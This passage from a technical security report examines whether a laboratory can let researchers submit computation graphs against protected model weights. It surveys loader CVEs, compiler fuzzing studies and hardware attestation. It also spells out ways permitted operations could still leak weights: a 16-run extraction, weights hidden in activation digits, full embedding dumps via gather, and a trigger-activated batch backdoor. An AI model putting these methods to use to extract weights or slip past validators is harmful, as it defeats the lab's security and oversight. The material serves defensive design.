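This is the PyTorch flaw most relevant to an allowlist, because the dangerous operators were official ones that worked as intended. A validator that accepted every operator in PyTorch's standard library would accept these too, even in a well-formed graph. Neither operator is in Core ATen, but a laboratory that extends its list beyond Core ATen has to check each addition for this kind of side effect. According to Conference Intel, projects that pinned a specific PyTorch release also left their users exposed long after a fix was available.

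The later flaw was in the restricted pickle reader itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) dates it to January 2026 and gives it a severity score of 8.8. The reader did not properly check some of the instructions in a file or confirm that the declared size of a tensor's storage matched the data supplied. A malicious file could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code. Zhou found this flaw too, and PyTorch fixed it in 2.10.0, the release in which ez-lbz found the PT2 problem.

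In April 2026, the security company Cato Networks (2026) reported a heap overflow, a form of memory corruption, that also bypassed restricted mode. This may be the January flaw or a separate one.

PyTorch's statements about restricted mode have become more cautious. The version 2.6 edition of PyTorch's *Security Policy* called it "secure to our knowledge", though with a much larger attack surface than safetensors, a simple format that stores only tensors. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added to the documentation that restricted mode doesn't prevent denial of service and that memory corruption might still be possible. A tensor that loads successfully can also cause trouble later, for example if other code uses its values as indices without checking them. PyTorch's current reference page, *torch.load*, warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

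The security policy also states that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. PyTorch recommends a sandbox for such models and does not count the risks described there as vulnerabilities. One of its rules is never to load an untrusted checkpoint (a file of saved weights) with restricted mode off. A caller of torch.export.load can't reliably follow that rule, because the function sets that mode internally.

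### Which PyTorch flaws a separate parser avoids

None of these flaws is in the JSON schema that describes an exported graph. A validator that accepts only the JSON file and reads it with its own parser avoids the three loading flaws:

| Flaw | Code at fault | Avoided by a separate JSON parser? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4538 | the PT2 loader's use of pickle | yes |
| January 2026 memory corruption | the restricted pickle reader | yes |
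| CVE-2025-32434 | TorchScript's loader and operators | yes, but a loose allowlist could admit similar operators |
| Crash in ctc_loss | the operator's kernel | no |

The last row comes from GitLab's advisory list *PyTorch*. The ctc_loss operator computes an error measure used in speech recognition, and in PyTorch 2.6.0 an attacker could use it to crash the program. A parser can't prevent this, because the graph may be valid and the fault is in the code that runs it. The service has to leave the operator off its allowlist or install a corrected kernel. Most language-model research doesn't need ctc_loss, but the service couldn't leave out matrix multiplication, so it would have to correct any flaw in that kernel.

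A separate parser also protects the service only if the service reads every other file safely. The researcher must supply the ordinary input x as well as the graph, and if the service accepted x as a torch.save file, it would need the pickle reader again. It should accept x either as raw numbers with a declared type and shape or as a safetensors file, which it should read by calling a safetensors parser directly. PyTorch 2.13 added safetensors support to torch.load, but that function also accepts pickled files, so an attacker could send one instead.

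Jobs that run on several machines create another vulnerability. According to PyTorch's security policy, the distributed features that connect these jobs' processes accept connections from anywhere and execute whatever work they receive without checks. An attacker who could reach these features from the submission side could bypass the validator. The service must therefore keep them on an internal network that carries no submissions.

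### ONNX's external files

The ONNX advisories from 2026 mostly concern the feature that stores a tensor's values in a separate file. OSV's *GHSA-p433-9wv8-28xj* (2026) describes CVE-2026-34447, which has a score of 5.5. It let ONNX's loader follow a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another file, and read data outside the model's directory. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) describes a path traversal by symbolic link in almost the same words but has a score of 8.7. The ONNX project fixed both in version 1.21.0.

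A loader flaw that allows file reading is serious here because weights are usually stored as files. The loader could copy the contents of a weight file into the submitted graph as an ordinary constant, which the graph could then return. The validator would find only a constant in a place where constants are expected.

OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* explains that onnx.load checked for symbolic links but not for hard links, which give an existing file a second name and look like regular files. This flaw became CVE-2026-34446. Another flaw, CVE-2026-34445, affected the Python module that handles external data. *ONNX ExternalDataInfo Attribute Injection Vulnerability (CWE-915) Fix* labels the advisory "Medium" but gives the CVE a score of 8.6.

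ONNX also had a flaw in how it wrote external data. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026), published in August, an attacker who could write to the output directory could plant a symbolic link there and make ONNX append data to one of the victim's other files. Version 1.21.0 fixed this too.

The previous section's rule of refusing every external file avoids all five flaws without the need to anticipate each kind of link. Submitting a graph as a single record also helps, because a lone ONNX file can't carry links, whereas an archive or a directory might.

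These flaws are another reason to run the laboratory's own validator before the ONNX checker. The code behind CVE-2026-34447 is in checker.cc, which is part of that checker, and the hard-link flaw involves the same file. A service that used the ONNX package to check whether a submission was safe could trigger the flaw by doing so. Even after validation, the checker should run in a process that can't open the weight files.

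Refusing external files doesn't protect against the memory errors in ONNX's shape inference and version converter, but a service that calculates shapes itself and pins its operator set needs neither component.

All five advisories concern the onnx package. ONNX Runtime has its own code for loading models, so installing onnx 1.21.0 or later would not fix a similar flaw there, if one exists. A laboratory that chooses ONNX Runtime as its execution engine has to follow that project's advisories separately. A laboratory that uses ONNX only as a boundary format and translates each graph to StableHLO needs neither loader in its trusted code base.

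### What LLVM and TensorFlow agree to protect

StableHLO's reader and compiler depend on LLVM. As of March 2026, LLVM's security policy listed no part of the project as security-sensitive, and it explicitly excluded language front-ends (the parts that read source code), such as clang for C. According to LLVM, a malicious C or Rust file can cause arbitrary code to execute inside the compiler, and developers have not hardened the front-ends against this.

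LLVM's security policy mentions neither MLIR nor its bytecode. LLVM invites people to report anything they believe is security-sensitive and, when in doubt, to assume that the policy covers it. A laboratory that reported a flaw in the bytecode reader might therefore get a coordinated fix, but LLVM hasn't promised one.

Tenable's *CVE-2023-26924* (2023) describes a segmentation fault, a crash caused by an invalid memory access, in MLIR's outlineSingleBlockRegion. This function moves a block of operations into a function of its own. Third parties dispute that the crash is a vulnerability, quoting LLVM's exclusion of language front-ends. The listing, updated in June 2026, still includes the dispute.

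The dispute depends on a broad reading of the exclusion, because code that restructures programs inside a compiler is not obviously a front-end. The dispute also doesn't settle the technical question. The published score of 5.5 is based on the assumption that an attacker can only crash the compiler, which would interrupt a weight service but not leak anything by itself. For a laboratory, the classification matters less than whether its compiler calls this function and whether an accepted graph can trigger the crash.

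TensorFlow's security policy equates using an untrusted graph with running untrusted code, and says that TensorFlow's operations are powerful enough to let a saved graph do anything an arbitrary program can. But it also says that compiling models through the entry points recommended in the XLA and JAX documentation "should be safe". TensorFlow counts a flaw as a vulnerability if it occurs in a use the policy describes as safe, so a flaw in those compilation routes should qualify.

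The two positions are compatible. A TensorFlow graph can contain operations that access files, whereas XLA mainly compiles tensor arithmetic. This supports the basic idea of a boundary format, because a small enough set of operations may be safe to accept even when the sender is not trusted. It is also the strongest assurance that any of these policies offers for a compiler, but it has several gaps for this use:

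- It covers compilation, not execution. The same policy recommends a sandbox for running untrusted models and warns that attackers may be able to use GPU side channels (indirect signals such as timing) to obtain data from other jobs.
- The recommended entry points normally start from a program in JAX or TensorFlow. A StableHLO file from an attacker would also pass through MLIR's bytecode reader, which the policy doesn't mention.
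- TensorFlow warns that some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools are not designed for untrusted data. A laboratory should keep them out of the service, even if they offer a convenient way to load a StableHLO file.
- The policy applies to repositories in the TensorFlow organization, but the OpenXLA project now maintains XLA and StableHLO.

XLA also uses LLVM to generate machine code, so TensorFlow's security assurance depends partly on LLVM, whose maintainers have designated no part of the code as security-sensitive. A laboratory that chose StableHLO would have to take on some of the responsibility for securing that code. Under LLVM's policy, anyone in its community can propose designating a part of the code as security-sensitive if they give a rationale and have support from other developers. MLIR's bytecode reader would be a reasonable candidate, though the laboratory would probably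 have to pay for much of the hardening.

Fixes may also arrive late for a pinned version. LLVM's security group decides case by case whether to adapt a fix to older releases, and acknowledges that this isn't always possible. By default, it waits at least 90 days before making a flaw public. Companies that ship products containing their own copy of LLVM can nominate a contact to join the group and hear about flaws earlier, but a laboratory that only runs LLVM internally may not qualify.

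### Why counts cannot rank the formats

The records above include five CVE numbers from 2026 for ONNX, two for PyTorch and none for MLIR. The projects differ in what they count as vulnerabilities, so these totals don't show that StableHLO is the safest of the three.

TensorFlow treats memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-grade model. PyTorch's ctc_loss crash has an advisory without meeting any such condition. A tiny file can make LLVM's bytecode reader request a huge amount of memory, but this might not count as a security issue under any of the three projects' policies. TensorFlow excludes crashes caused by a hostile model, PyTorch's documentation disclaims protection against denial of service even in restricted mode, and LLVM has designated nothing for protection.

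The formats have also received different amounts of scrutiny. Ji'an Zhou found both confirmed flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader, so one person's choice of target accounts for much of that record. All five ONNX flaws involve the same feature, probably because one discovery led people to examine the code around it. People download PyTorch and ONNX models from public sites every day, which gives attackers and researchers a reason to study those loaders. StableHLO files mostly pass between a framework and a compiler that belong to the same organization, and far fewer people have had a reason to attack that route.

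The databases are also inconsistent. Debian's page for CVE-2026-4538 marks PyTorch 1.7.1 and 1.13.1 as vulnerable, although both predate torch.export. OSV lists only version 2.10.0. OSV and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) file the January memory corruption under a package called "pytorch", but the package users install is "torch", so a scanner that searched those two entries for the installed package's name would find no match. The two ONNX symbolic-link entries have nearly the same description, but one scorer assumed a local attacker who needs the victim's help and the other assumed a remote attacker who doesn't.

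The location of flaws is more useful to a laboratory than their number because it shows which components to leave out. For the components it keeps, the laboratory can't rely on automatic alerts alone. It should also compare each new release's code with the version it runs, and check even the changes that developers describe as ordinary bug fixes. With StableHLO, that means following LLVM and XLA as well as the StableHLO repository.

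## Fuzzing experiments on graph parsers and compilers

Fuzzing finds flaws more systematically than collecting vulnerability reports does. A fuzzer generates thousands or millions of inputs, runs other software on them, and records crashes and other failures.

Fuzzing with malformed files mostly tests the parser, because later code never receives a file that the parser rejects. To test the compiler, a fuzzer has to produce valid graphs, in which all types and shapes agree. Compiler bugs matter more for a weight service. A laboratory can isolate the parser, but the validator is supposed to pass valid graphs to the compiler.

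### Malformed files

LLVM's *mlir-text-parser-fuzzer.cpp* feeds arbitrary text to MLIR's parser and discards the result. It skips any input that starts with the bytecode marker, so it never runs the bytecode reader that a StableHLO service needs. It also registers no dialects, so it doesn't run the code that decodes and checks VHLO and StableHLO operations.

LLVM's *[Bug 163337] [mlir] SEGV `--test-bytecode-roundtrip=test-kind=4`* (2025) concerns a segmentation fault in a test that writes a program as bytecode and reads it back. The fault could be in the writer or the reader, and a service that re-serializes accepted graphs would use both.

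FLEX, a fuzzer built on a language model, found bugs in the text parser. In *Interleaved Learning and Exploration*, Sun, Suo and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model on 15,344 functions from MLIR's own tests and used it to write new programs. They ran each valid program through 237 compiler passes (steps that rewrite or translate a program), one at a time. FLEX found 80 new bugs in 30 days, 10 of which crashed MLIR before any pass ran. Developers fixed seven of those ten. The seven came from missing checks, unsupported types and one faulty pattern, and none was an invalid memory access.

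An older audit covered LLVM more broadly. In *LLVM Fuzzing Audit*, Korczynski and Korczynski (2024) found that LLVM's setup in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had been broken for more than a year. They repaired it, raised its coverage from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines of code, and fixed 11 issues, 8 of which were memory corruption.

The auditors added or extended fuzzers for LLVM's own IR, object files and code generators, but not for MLIR. The audit is still relevant to StableHLO because XLA uses LLVM to generate machine code. One extended fuzzer now covers eight more processor types, including NVIDIA's GPUs.

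The audit also reports that OSS-Fuzz publishes each LLVM bug immediately, with an input that reproduces it, and that about 400 were open at the time. An attacker could download these inputs and look for one that works on the laboratory's pinned version. The laboratory should therefore run the same inputs against its own build before each release.

### Valid graphs

Researchers have tested machine-learning software with generated graphs for years. *Graph-Based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engine* (2020) describes an early method that generated whole models. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later NNSmith builds a graph one operator at a time, following each operator's rules to keep the graph valid. MLIRSmith generates MLIR programs by filling in templates.

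Because a wrong number is harder to recognize than a crash, fuzzers also run the same graph without the compiler, or with different compiler settings, and compare the results. They count only differences above a threshold, to allow for rounding.

Newer fuzzers have found many bugs that NNSmith missed. In *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that random graphs rarely contain the exact structures that trigger a compiler's optimizations. Their fuzzer, OATest, took 3,058 such structures from the developers' tests for ONNX Runtime and TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler, and inserted them into NNSmith's graphs. In two weeks it found 40 bugs in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42 of these, of which 36 were crashes and 6 were wrong or inconsistent results. In a separate comparison, with five 12-hour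 runs on each compiler, OATest found 42 bugs and NNSmith found 5.

*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the same two compilers and Inductor, the compiler behind PyTorch's torch.compile. It reports 25 bugs, of which 15 are crashes and 10 are wrong results. One wrong result comes from a graph that applies softmax, sums each row and rounds the total down. Inductor replaces the sum with exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic the sum can fall slightly below 1. The correct output is then 0, but the compiled program returns 1.

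Inductor is one way to run an ExportedProgram, and bugs in torch.compile are common. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examined 296 bug reports that the PyTorch team had marked as high priority over a year, and 138 of them concerned torch.compile.

Vaidya, Böhme and D'Antoni (2025) fuzzed MLIR compilers in *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models*. They extracted a grammar from each dialect's definitions, constrained a language model to generate programs that follow it, and then altered those programs to reach more of the compiler. Their tool, Germinator, found 88 bugs in six projects, including MLIR and Torch-MLIR, which imports PyTorch models. At most 14 percent of the model's programs passed MLIR's checks, so the experiment tested the checks as well as the compiler.

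In one case, a loop without a counter variable crashed the verifier, which assumed that every loop had one. This is another reason to run the laboratory's own validator before MLIR's verifier. *MLIR-Smith* (2026) reports further bugs in MLIR and LLVM, found by comparing results. Its random program generator is separate from the similarly named MLIRSmith.

### Memory errors on the GPU

Crashes mostly interrupt the service, but an operator that reads outside its tensors could expose weights. Fuzzers that vary the structure of a graph seldom look for such errors. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead ran single operators with valid but extreme settings and used an NVIDIA tool to check memory accesses. It found 13 bugs in the PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle frameworks. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those gave no visible sign of failure.

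| Operator | Framework | Memory error |
|---|---|---|
| conv_transpose2d | PyTorch | write outside the tensor |
| bmm_sparse | PyTorch | misaligned write |
| adaptive_avg_pool2d | PyTorch | write outside the tensor |
| replication_pad2d | PyTorch | write outside the tensor |
| adaptive_max_pool2d | PyTorch | write outside the tensor |
| conv_transpose3d | PyTorch | read outside shared memory |
| Conv2D | TensorFlow | read outside the tensor |

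The two out-of-bounds reads could leak data directly if the values they returned reached the output. The writes may be just as dangerous because, according to Li and colleagues, GPUs do not prevent a program from overwriting executable code in memory. An attacker might use one to change what the GPU runs next.

One of their examples is a PyTorch call to pool 64,000 numbers into an output of about 2.7 billion. That count exceeds the maximum value of a signed 32-bit integer, which kernels often use as an index. A validator could refuse every tensor with more than 2,147,483,647 elements. That limit would also rule out an explicit attention matrix for 100,000 tokens, unless the service replaced the attention pattern with a fused kernel before checking sizes.

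### State left by earlier jobs

A compiler can also fail because of state it saved during an earlier call. Ge and colleagues ran sequences of calls on compilers from PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore. They compared the results without compilation, with the compiler reset before each call, and with its saved state kept. Their fuzzer, Rondo, found 117 bugs, 35 of which appeared only when the compiler kept state from an earlier call.

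They also collected 26 older bugs of this kind. In one, a compiled PyTorch model kept using its old weights after the program loaded new ones. In a service that handles several models, a similar bug could run a researcher's graph on weights the researcher isn't allowed to use. The validator would have approved the correct weights, so it could not detect the substitution.

The safest design starts a new compiler process for each job and shares no cache between jobs, which adds compilation time. The service could recover some of that time by reusing machine code only when the complete graph, the compiler version and all settings match. It would still bind the weights again for each run.

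### AI agents and Google's TPU compiler

The largest of these experiments tested XLA, the compiler most closely tied to StableHLO. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) describes how Google tests the version of XLA for its own AI chips (TPUs). The ordinary test suite has nearly 200,000 cases and runs more than a million tests in one pass, but it still missed compilation errors.

Google first generated random programs, then tested operations taken from its production models with unusual compiler settings. It now also uses groups of AI agents. Some read the compiler's source code and write fuzzers for particular passes. These fuzzers run mostly on simulated chips. Other agents reduce each failing program to a small example, write a fix and a test, and review each other's work. Human maintainers must approve every change. Google's whole testing effort has led to fixes for more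 than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review.

Cano and colleagues focused on wrong results but also described memory errors. Faulty machine code may copy data from addresses outside a tensor or read uninitialized on-chip memory. The service should therefore clear on-chip memory between jobs.

The agents had to learn which differences between the compiler's output and the reference program's were real bugs. For example, if a graph sums numbers with reduce but starts from a value other than zero, XLA's rules leave the result undefined, so the two outputs may differ without there being a bug. A validator can require the neutral starting value, which is zero for a sum and minus infinity for a maximum. The attention example in the section on operator sets uses these values.

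The tests start from JAX programs or XLA's internal IRs, not from StableHLO files written by an attacker, so they provide more evidence about the compiler than about the bytecode reader. An attacker could also use AI agents to search for bugs, at least in the parts of XLA with public source code.

| Study | Software | New bugs | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | MLIR | 80 | crashes, including 3 known invalid memory accesses |
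| Vaidya and colleagues | six MLIR projects | 88 | mostly crashes, including 6 memory-safety bugs |
| Shen and colleagues | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 56 | 36 crashes and 6 wrong or inconsistent results among 42 confirmed |
| Feng and colleagues | TVM, Inductor, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 15 crashes, 10 wrong results |
| Li and colleagues | PyTorch, TensorFlow, PaddlePaddle | 13 | 7 memory errors, 6 other failures |
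| Ge and colleagues | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow, MindSpore | 117 | 35 caused by state from earlier calls |
| Cano and colleagues | XLA for TPUs | 142 fixed, 103 under review | wrong results were the main target |

### Why artificial inputs matter here

Maintainers don't treat every one of these bugs as urgent. In *Fuzzing MLIR Infrastructure*, a thread on LLVM's forum, someone who had reported several crashes asked why so few received a response. A maintainer replied that many fuzzer crashes come from inputs so artificial that nobody considers the crashes a high priority. Many of MLIR's test passes were also never meant to withstand fuzzing.

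The same maintainer did not defend this as a goal, and wrote that passes should be "conservative and resilient against any input IR". Another participant said that reports about important conversion passes, which should handle any valid program, get more attention than reports about test passes. Developers had fixed 44 of the 80 bugs that Sun and colleagues reported, and 22 were still waiting for a reply.

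This ranking makes sense for a compiler with cooperative users, because developers have limited time and a bug that no real model triggers harms nobody. Google's agents apply a similar rule when they compile representative production models to check whether any reach the faulty code.

A hostile submitter can trigger bugs that ordinary models rarely would, because the attacker chooses the input and it need not resemble a real model. The attacker can install the same compiler elsewhere, test millions of strange graphs unnoticed, and submit only the one that works. A low-priority bug may be more useful to an attacker than an urgent one, since it is likely to stay open longer and the public report often includes a working example.

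A laboratory therefore needs its own ranking of bugs, based on whether an allowed graph can reach the faulty code and what that code could expose. An out-of-bounds read in an allowed operator should come first even if no normal model triggers it. A crash in a test pass can wait if the service never runs that pass.

### Whether an allowlist could exclude the bugs

Some bugs involve operators that a laboratory can refuse. Ordinary language models need none of the PyTorch operators in the memory-error table, so leaving out transposed convolution, pooling, padding and sparse multiplication would have little effect on most researchers. It would affect work on images or audio more. But an allowlist cannot leave out softmax and sum, which together triggered the Inductor bug described above.

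Restricting element types also helps. Feng and colleagues ran an older fuzzer, NeuRI, on ONNX Runtime and got 276 crash reports from 10,000 programs. Of these, 272 occurred because the function erf was not implemented for 64-bit floating-point numbers, which language models rarely use. When they ran their own fuzzer on Inductor, 563 of 594 crashes came from the way Inductor converted booleans on certain processors. Attention masks need booleans, so a laboratory would have to fix that bug or avoid the affected processors.

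These figures make bugs look more concentrated than they are, because they are counts of reports rather than distinct bugs. Refusing 64-bit erf would remove almost 99 percent of the ONNX Runtime reports but only one of the two underlying bugs, and the other would be enough for an attacker.

A laboratory could also reduce exposure by turning off optional compiler optimizations, although jobs would run more slowly. Of the 42 confirmed bugs found with OATest, 33 were in optimizations. Turning off a few would not be enough, because those bugs involved 26 different optimizations. The laboratory also can't turn off the conversion passes that translate a graph towards machine code, which contained 28 of the 80 bugs found with FLEX.

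The service could also refuse particular combinations of operators. Feng and colleagues described each known bug as a pattern of operators, settings, types and connections, so that their fuzzer would stop triggering it. A pattern took a median of 30 minutes to write, and for 21 of their 25 bugs, a single pattern covered every observed trigger.

This could protect a service while it waits for a fix, but it is not reliable against an attacker, who would look for variants that the patterns miss. For one TVM bug, the fuzzer produced 36 crashes without patterns and still produced 25 with four patterns in place.

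### What the experiments leave unknown

Even a long fuzzing campaign reaches only part of a compiler. Feng and colleagues' fuzzer covered 21 percent of the measured branches (the alternative paths through the code) in TVM, 15 percent in ONNX Runtime and less than 4 percent in PyTorch. FLEX covered 28 percent of MLIR's lines. In a 24-hour comparison, FLEX found 53 bugs, 46 of which four other fuzzers missed.

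The choice of fuzzer can also reverse the result. NeuRI produced 276 crashes in ONNX Runtime, while Feng and colleagues' fuzzer produced none from the same number of programs, although it later found six bugs there. Comparing the totals for XLA and ONNX Runtime is even harder, and can't establish which format has the safer compiler, because Google used its own engineers, chips and AI agents on XLA.

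The totals also don't measure how many bugs an attacker could exploit. A failed internal check only stops the compiler, while an invalid memory write might let an attacker take over the process. OSS-Fuzz labels memory corruption in LLVM as a security issue, but Korczynski and Korczynski note that the actual risk depends on how each component is used.

A laboratory can get more relevant evidence by fuzzing its own service. The generator would build graphs using only the operators, types and sizes on the allowlist, and send each one through the real validator and the pinned compiler. The test machine would hold random numbers instead of real weights. Each run could fill nearby memory and the other weight tensors with recognizable values, then search the output for them. This would catch some leaks that don't crash the program or noticeably change its result. A short allowlist makes fuzzing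 more thorough for the same computing time, and the laboratory can repeat the tests whenever it adds an operator or updates the compiler.

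## What a graph of permitted operations can still do

A compiler with no bugs would still run a harmful graph correctly. An operator allowlist restricts which operations run but not where information goes. In the simplest case, a graph takes the weight matrix W as an input and returns it as its output. This graph contains no operators, so it passes the allowlist.

The validator's output check rejects that graph. It can also trace through transposes, slices and reshapes, which only move numbers around, but it stops working once the graph does any arithmetic.

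### Why types and shapes don't reveal a leak

The researcher can recover the weights of the example layer, y = relu(xW + b), without changing the graph. The first run sets the first of the four input numbers to a large value t and the others to zero. Each output is then tw + b, where w is a weight from the first row of W, if that total is positive. A second run with 2t gives 2tw + b, and subtracting the first result leaves tw. Negative weights need −t and −2t instead. Recovering the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors, takes four runs for each of the four rows, or 16 in all, which return only 192 bytes.

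The algebra gets much harder for a network with many layers. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered a model's exact final layer through an ordinary API. A graph format gives the attacker more access than an API does, because the attacker can request any intermediate value.

An attacker can also hide weights inside a genuine result. Suppose an experiment returns 8,192 activations, the values that a layer produces. Using only multiplication, rounding and addition, the graph could keep the first three digits of each activation and replace the next two with a weight rounded to one of 16 levels. An activation of 1.2374 might become 1.2311, where the final 11 encodes the weight. The output has the expected type and shape, and its values are almost right, but it carries 4 KB of weights.

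The service could round every output to three digits, which would remove data hidden in the later digits. The attacker could then hide data in some of the remaining digits, or return scrambled weights in place of a few activations. If the graph multiplies the weight matrix W by a random matrix that the attacker knows, the result looks like noise to the service, but the attacker can undo the multiplication.

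Better tests would catch clumsier attempts to extract the weights, but almost every useful output reveals something about the weights because activations are functions of them. How much an attacker can reconstruct depends on the whole series of jobs and on what the attacker already knows, neither of which appears in any single file.

### Composition attacks

Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks as sequences of small operations that together form a channel out of the enclave. An embedding layer is an easy example, because the service has to permit gather for the layer's row lookups and interpretability researchers often need the result. If a researcher submits every token ID from 0 to 99,999 and returns gather's output, they get the complete embedding matrix, which is 1.6 GB of weights at 8,192 16-bit numbers per row.

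*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a related attack on ONNX language models. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. The researchers added a few operators that sum part of the model's stored attention data and compare the total with a constant. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the total matches the constant, and the graph copies another user's output into the attacker's. The copying works every time the trigger activates. This attack steals other users' outputs, but a graph could send weights to the output in the same way.

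The SL5 Standard suggests two defences. In the first, the accelerator's firmware runs operations only in an approved sequence. In the second, the laboratory allows only fused kernels that it has verified don't leak data, alone or in combination. A fused kernel performs several operations as one compiled unit. Fused kernels don't require help from the chip's manufacturer, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that they may make the system more complex to build. Thiergart and colleagues also say it is an open question whether such mechanisms are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability.

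Interpretability is probably the hardest of these, because each new experiment is a new sequence and a fused kernel hides the intermediate values the researcher wants to see. The standard's approved sequences are also meant for a different attacker, a compromised host computer that rearranges a legitimate workload, whereas a researcher who submits a graph chooses the sequence.

### What Ascend-CC checks

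The standard's example of sequence verification is Ascend-CC, which Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, built into the firmware of a Huawei AI accelerator. The design trusts the accelerator and nothing else in the machine. It relies on message authentication codes, short tags that only someone with a secret key can compute and that change if the data changes. A job runs as follows:

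1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operator binaries, and computes a tag over the binaries in their intended order.
2. The host copies everything to the accelerator and fills a queue with tasks. Each task contains the memory address of the binary it will run.
3. The owner of the input data receives the list of addresses and computes a tag over it, and another over the model owner's tag.
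4. When the host starts the job, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to its memory. It then recomputes the tag from the addresses in the queue and stops if the tags differ.
5. The accelerator decrypts the binaries, checks each one and their order, and only then decrypts the weights.

The host therefore can't add a task that copies weights, or remove or reorder the legitimate tasks. The accelerator also encrypts the results before it lets the host read that part of memory again.

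These checks slow a model only slightly on long inputs. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, they added 0.91 percent to the running time of a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028 percent for one with 8 billion. With only 50 tokens, the overhead for the small model rose to 16 percent. Loading that model also took 50 to 71 percent longer, although *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues), a later version of the work, reports a delay of only 0.17 seconds. The later paper also reports an overhead of 0.16 percent when training a model with 162 million parameters.

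All these tests used a single accelerator with one customer at a time. Large models would need to be split across several chips, which would require fast encryption between them. The researchers left this for future work.

The threat model excludes side channels, denial of service and attempts to reconstruct a model from its outputs. Dhar and colleagues also exclude operator bugs that copy weights to the output. These exclusions make sense when the model's owner supplies the program, but a weight service receives its programs from the attacker. The service would have to sign each graph that its validator accepts, in the owner's place. The accelerator would then run that graph, even if the graph performed the 16-run extraction above. Attestation (proof of what the hardware is running) can protect the validator's decision from tampering, but it can't correct a decision to accept a harmful graph.

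A laboratory also shouldn't assume that other products check as much. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) surveyed 51 designs for protected accelerators and found that most attestation schemes lack features they need to be reliable.

### Labels that follow the weights

Information-flow control attaches a label to each protected value and passes the label on to everything computed from it. In the example layer, the labels spread like this:

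```
x               input
W, b            weights
xW              input + weights
xW + b          input + weights
relu(xW + b)    input + weights
```

The strictest rule is non-interference, under which changing a protected value must never change what an observer sees. Applied to the weights, this rule would forbid inference, because it rejects y and the output of every other graph that uses the model.

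Küchler and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the weights a neutral label and tracking users instead. Their checker numbers the users in a batch and records the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced each element of each tensor. If the two numbers differ, data from more than one user has mixed. Most operators have simple rules. For example, relu passes labels through unchanged, addition merges the labels of its two inputs, and matrix multiplication merges those of a whole row and column. Operators such as Gather, which move data to computed positions, need their own rules.

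The checker proved 361 of 1,680 ONNX model files from a public site free of leaks between users and flagged 269. The flagged models leak because they use DynamicQuantizeLinear, an operator that finds the smallest and largest values across the whole batch, so one user's data slightly affects another's results. The checker neither proved nor flagged the other 1,050 files. The method needs fixed shapes and a rule for every operator, and each proof applies only to the input sizes tested. Checking took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models.

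A weight service could use the same technique wherever two things should be fully independent. It could prove that one researcher's output doesn't depend on another's input, or that a job doesn't use weights belonging to a different model. For the weights a researcher may use, the service needs an exception, called declassification, that lets labelled data leave in a limited form. Any result that carries the weight label and leaves the enclave would then count against the researcher's quota.

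Labels record only that a value depends on the weights, not how much it reveals about them. A service might try to block copying of the weights W by requiring every output to depend on the researcher's input x as well. The attacker could satisfy that rule by returning W plus a tiny multiple of x.

### How much an output limit protects

A limit on outgoing data works without any understanding of the graph. If the weights occupy one terabyte and the hardware lets one megabyte per second leave the enclave, a full copy takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB.

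But a thief may not need the full terabyte. Brown and colleagues compressed models by replacing small groups of weights with the closest entries from a table. This damages the model, but the thief can repair it with more training. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much data as its developers had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at 1.52 bits, but that model received much less retraining. They also compressed a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.1 bits per weight with little numerical error, but didn't test how well it worked afterwards.

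The table below lists the times for one terabyte of 16-bit weights. The last column applies RAND's ceiling of 1 percent of the weights per year, an average of about 317 bytes per second.

| Bits kept per weight | Size of the copy | At 1 MB per second | At 10 GB per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 100 years |
| 4 | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 25 years |
| 1.15 | 72 GB | 20 hours | 7.2 years |
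| 0.1 | 6.25 GB | 1.7 hours | 7.5 months |

A limit of one megabyte per second is therefore far too high. A lower limit also gives the laboratory more time to notice the theft. In Brown and colleagues' model, a thief who has a probability p of being detected each day succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ if the theft takes T days. If p is 0.1 percent, a 20-hour theft almost always succeeds, but one that takes 7.2 years succeeds only about 7 percent of the time.

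The allowlist won't prevent the compression either, because finding the closest table entry takes multiplication, addition and a search for the smallest value, and ordinary research needs all three. Training the model to resist compression raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent when Brown and colleagues tried it.

The limit also depends on several assumptions:

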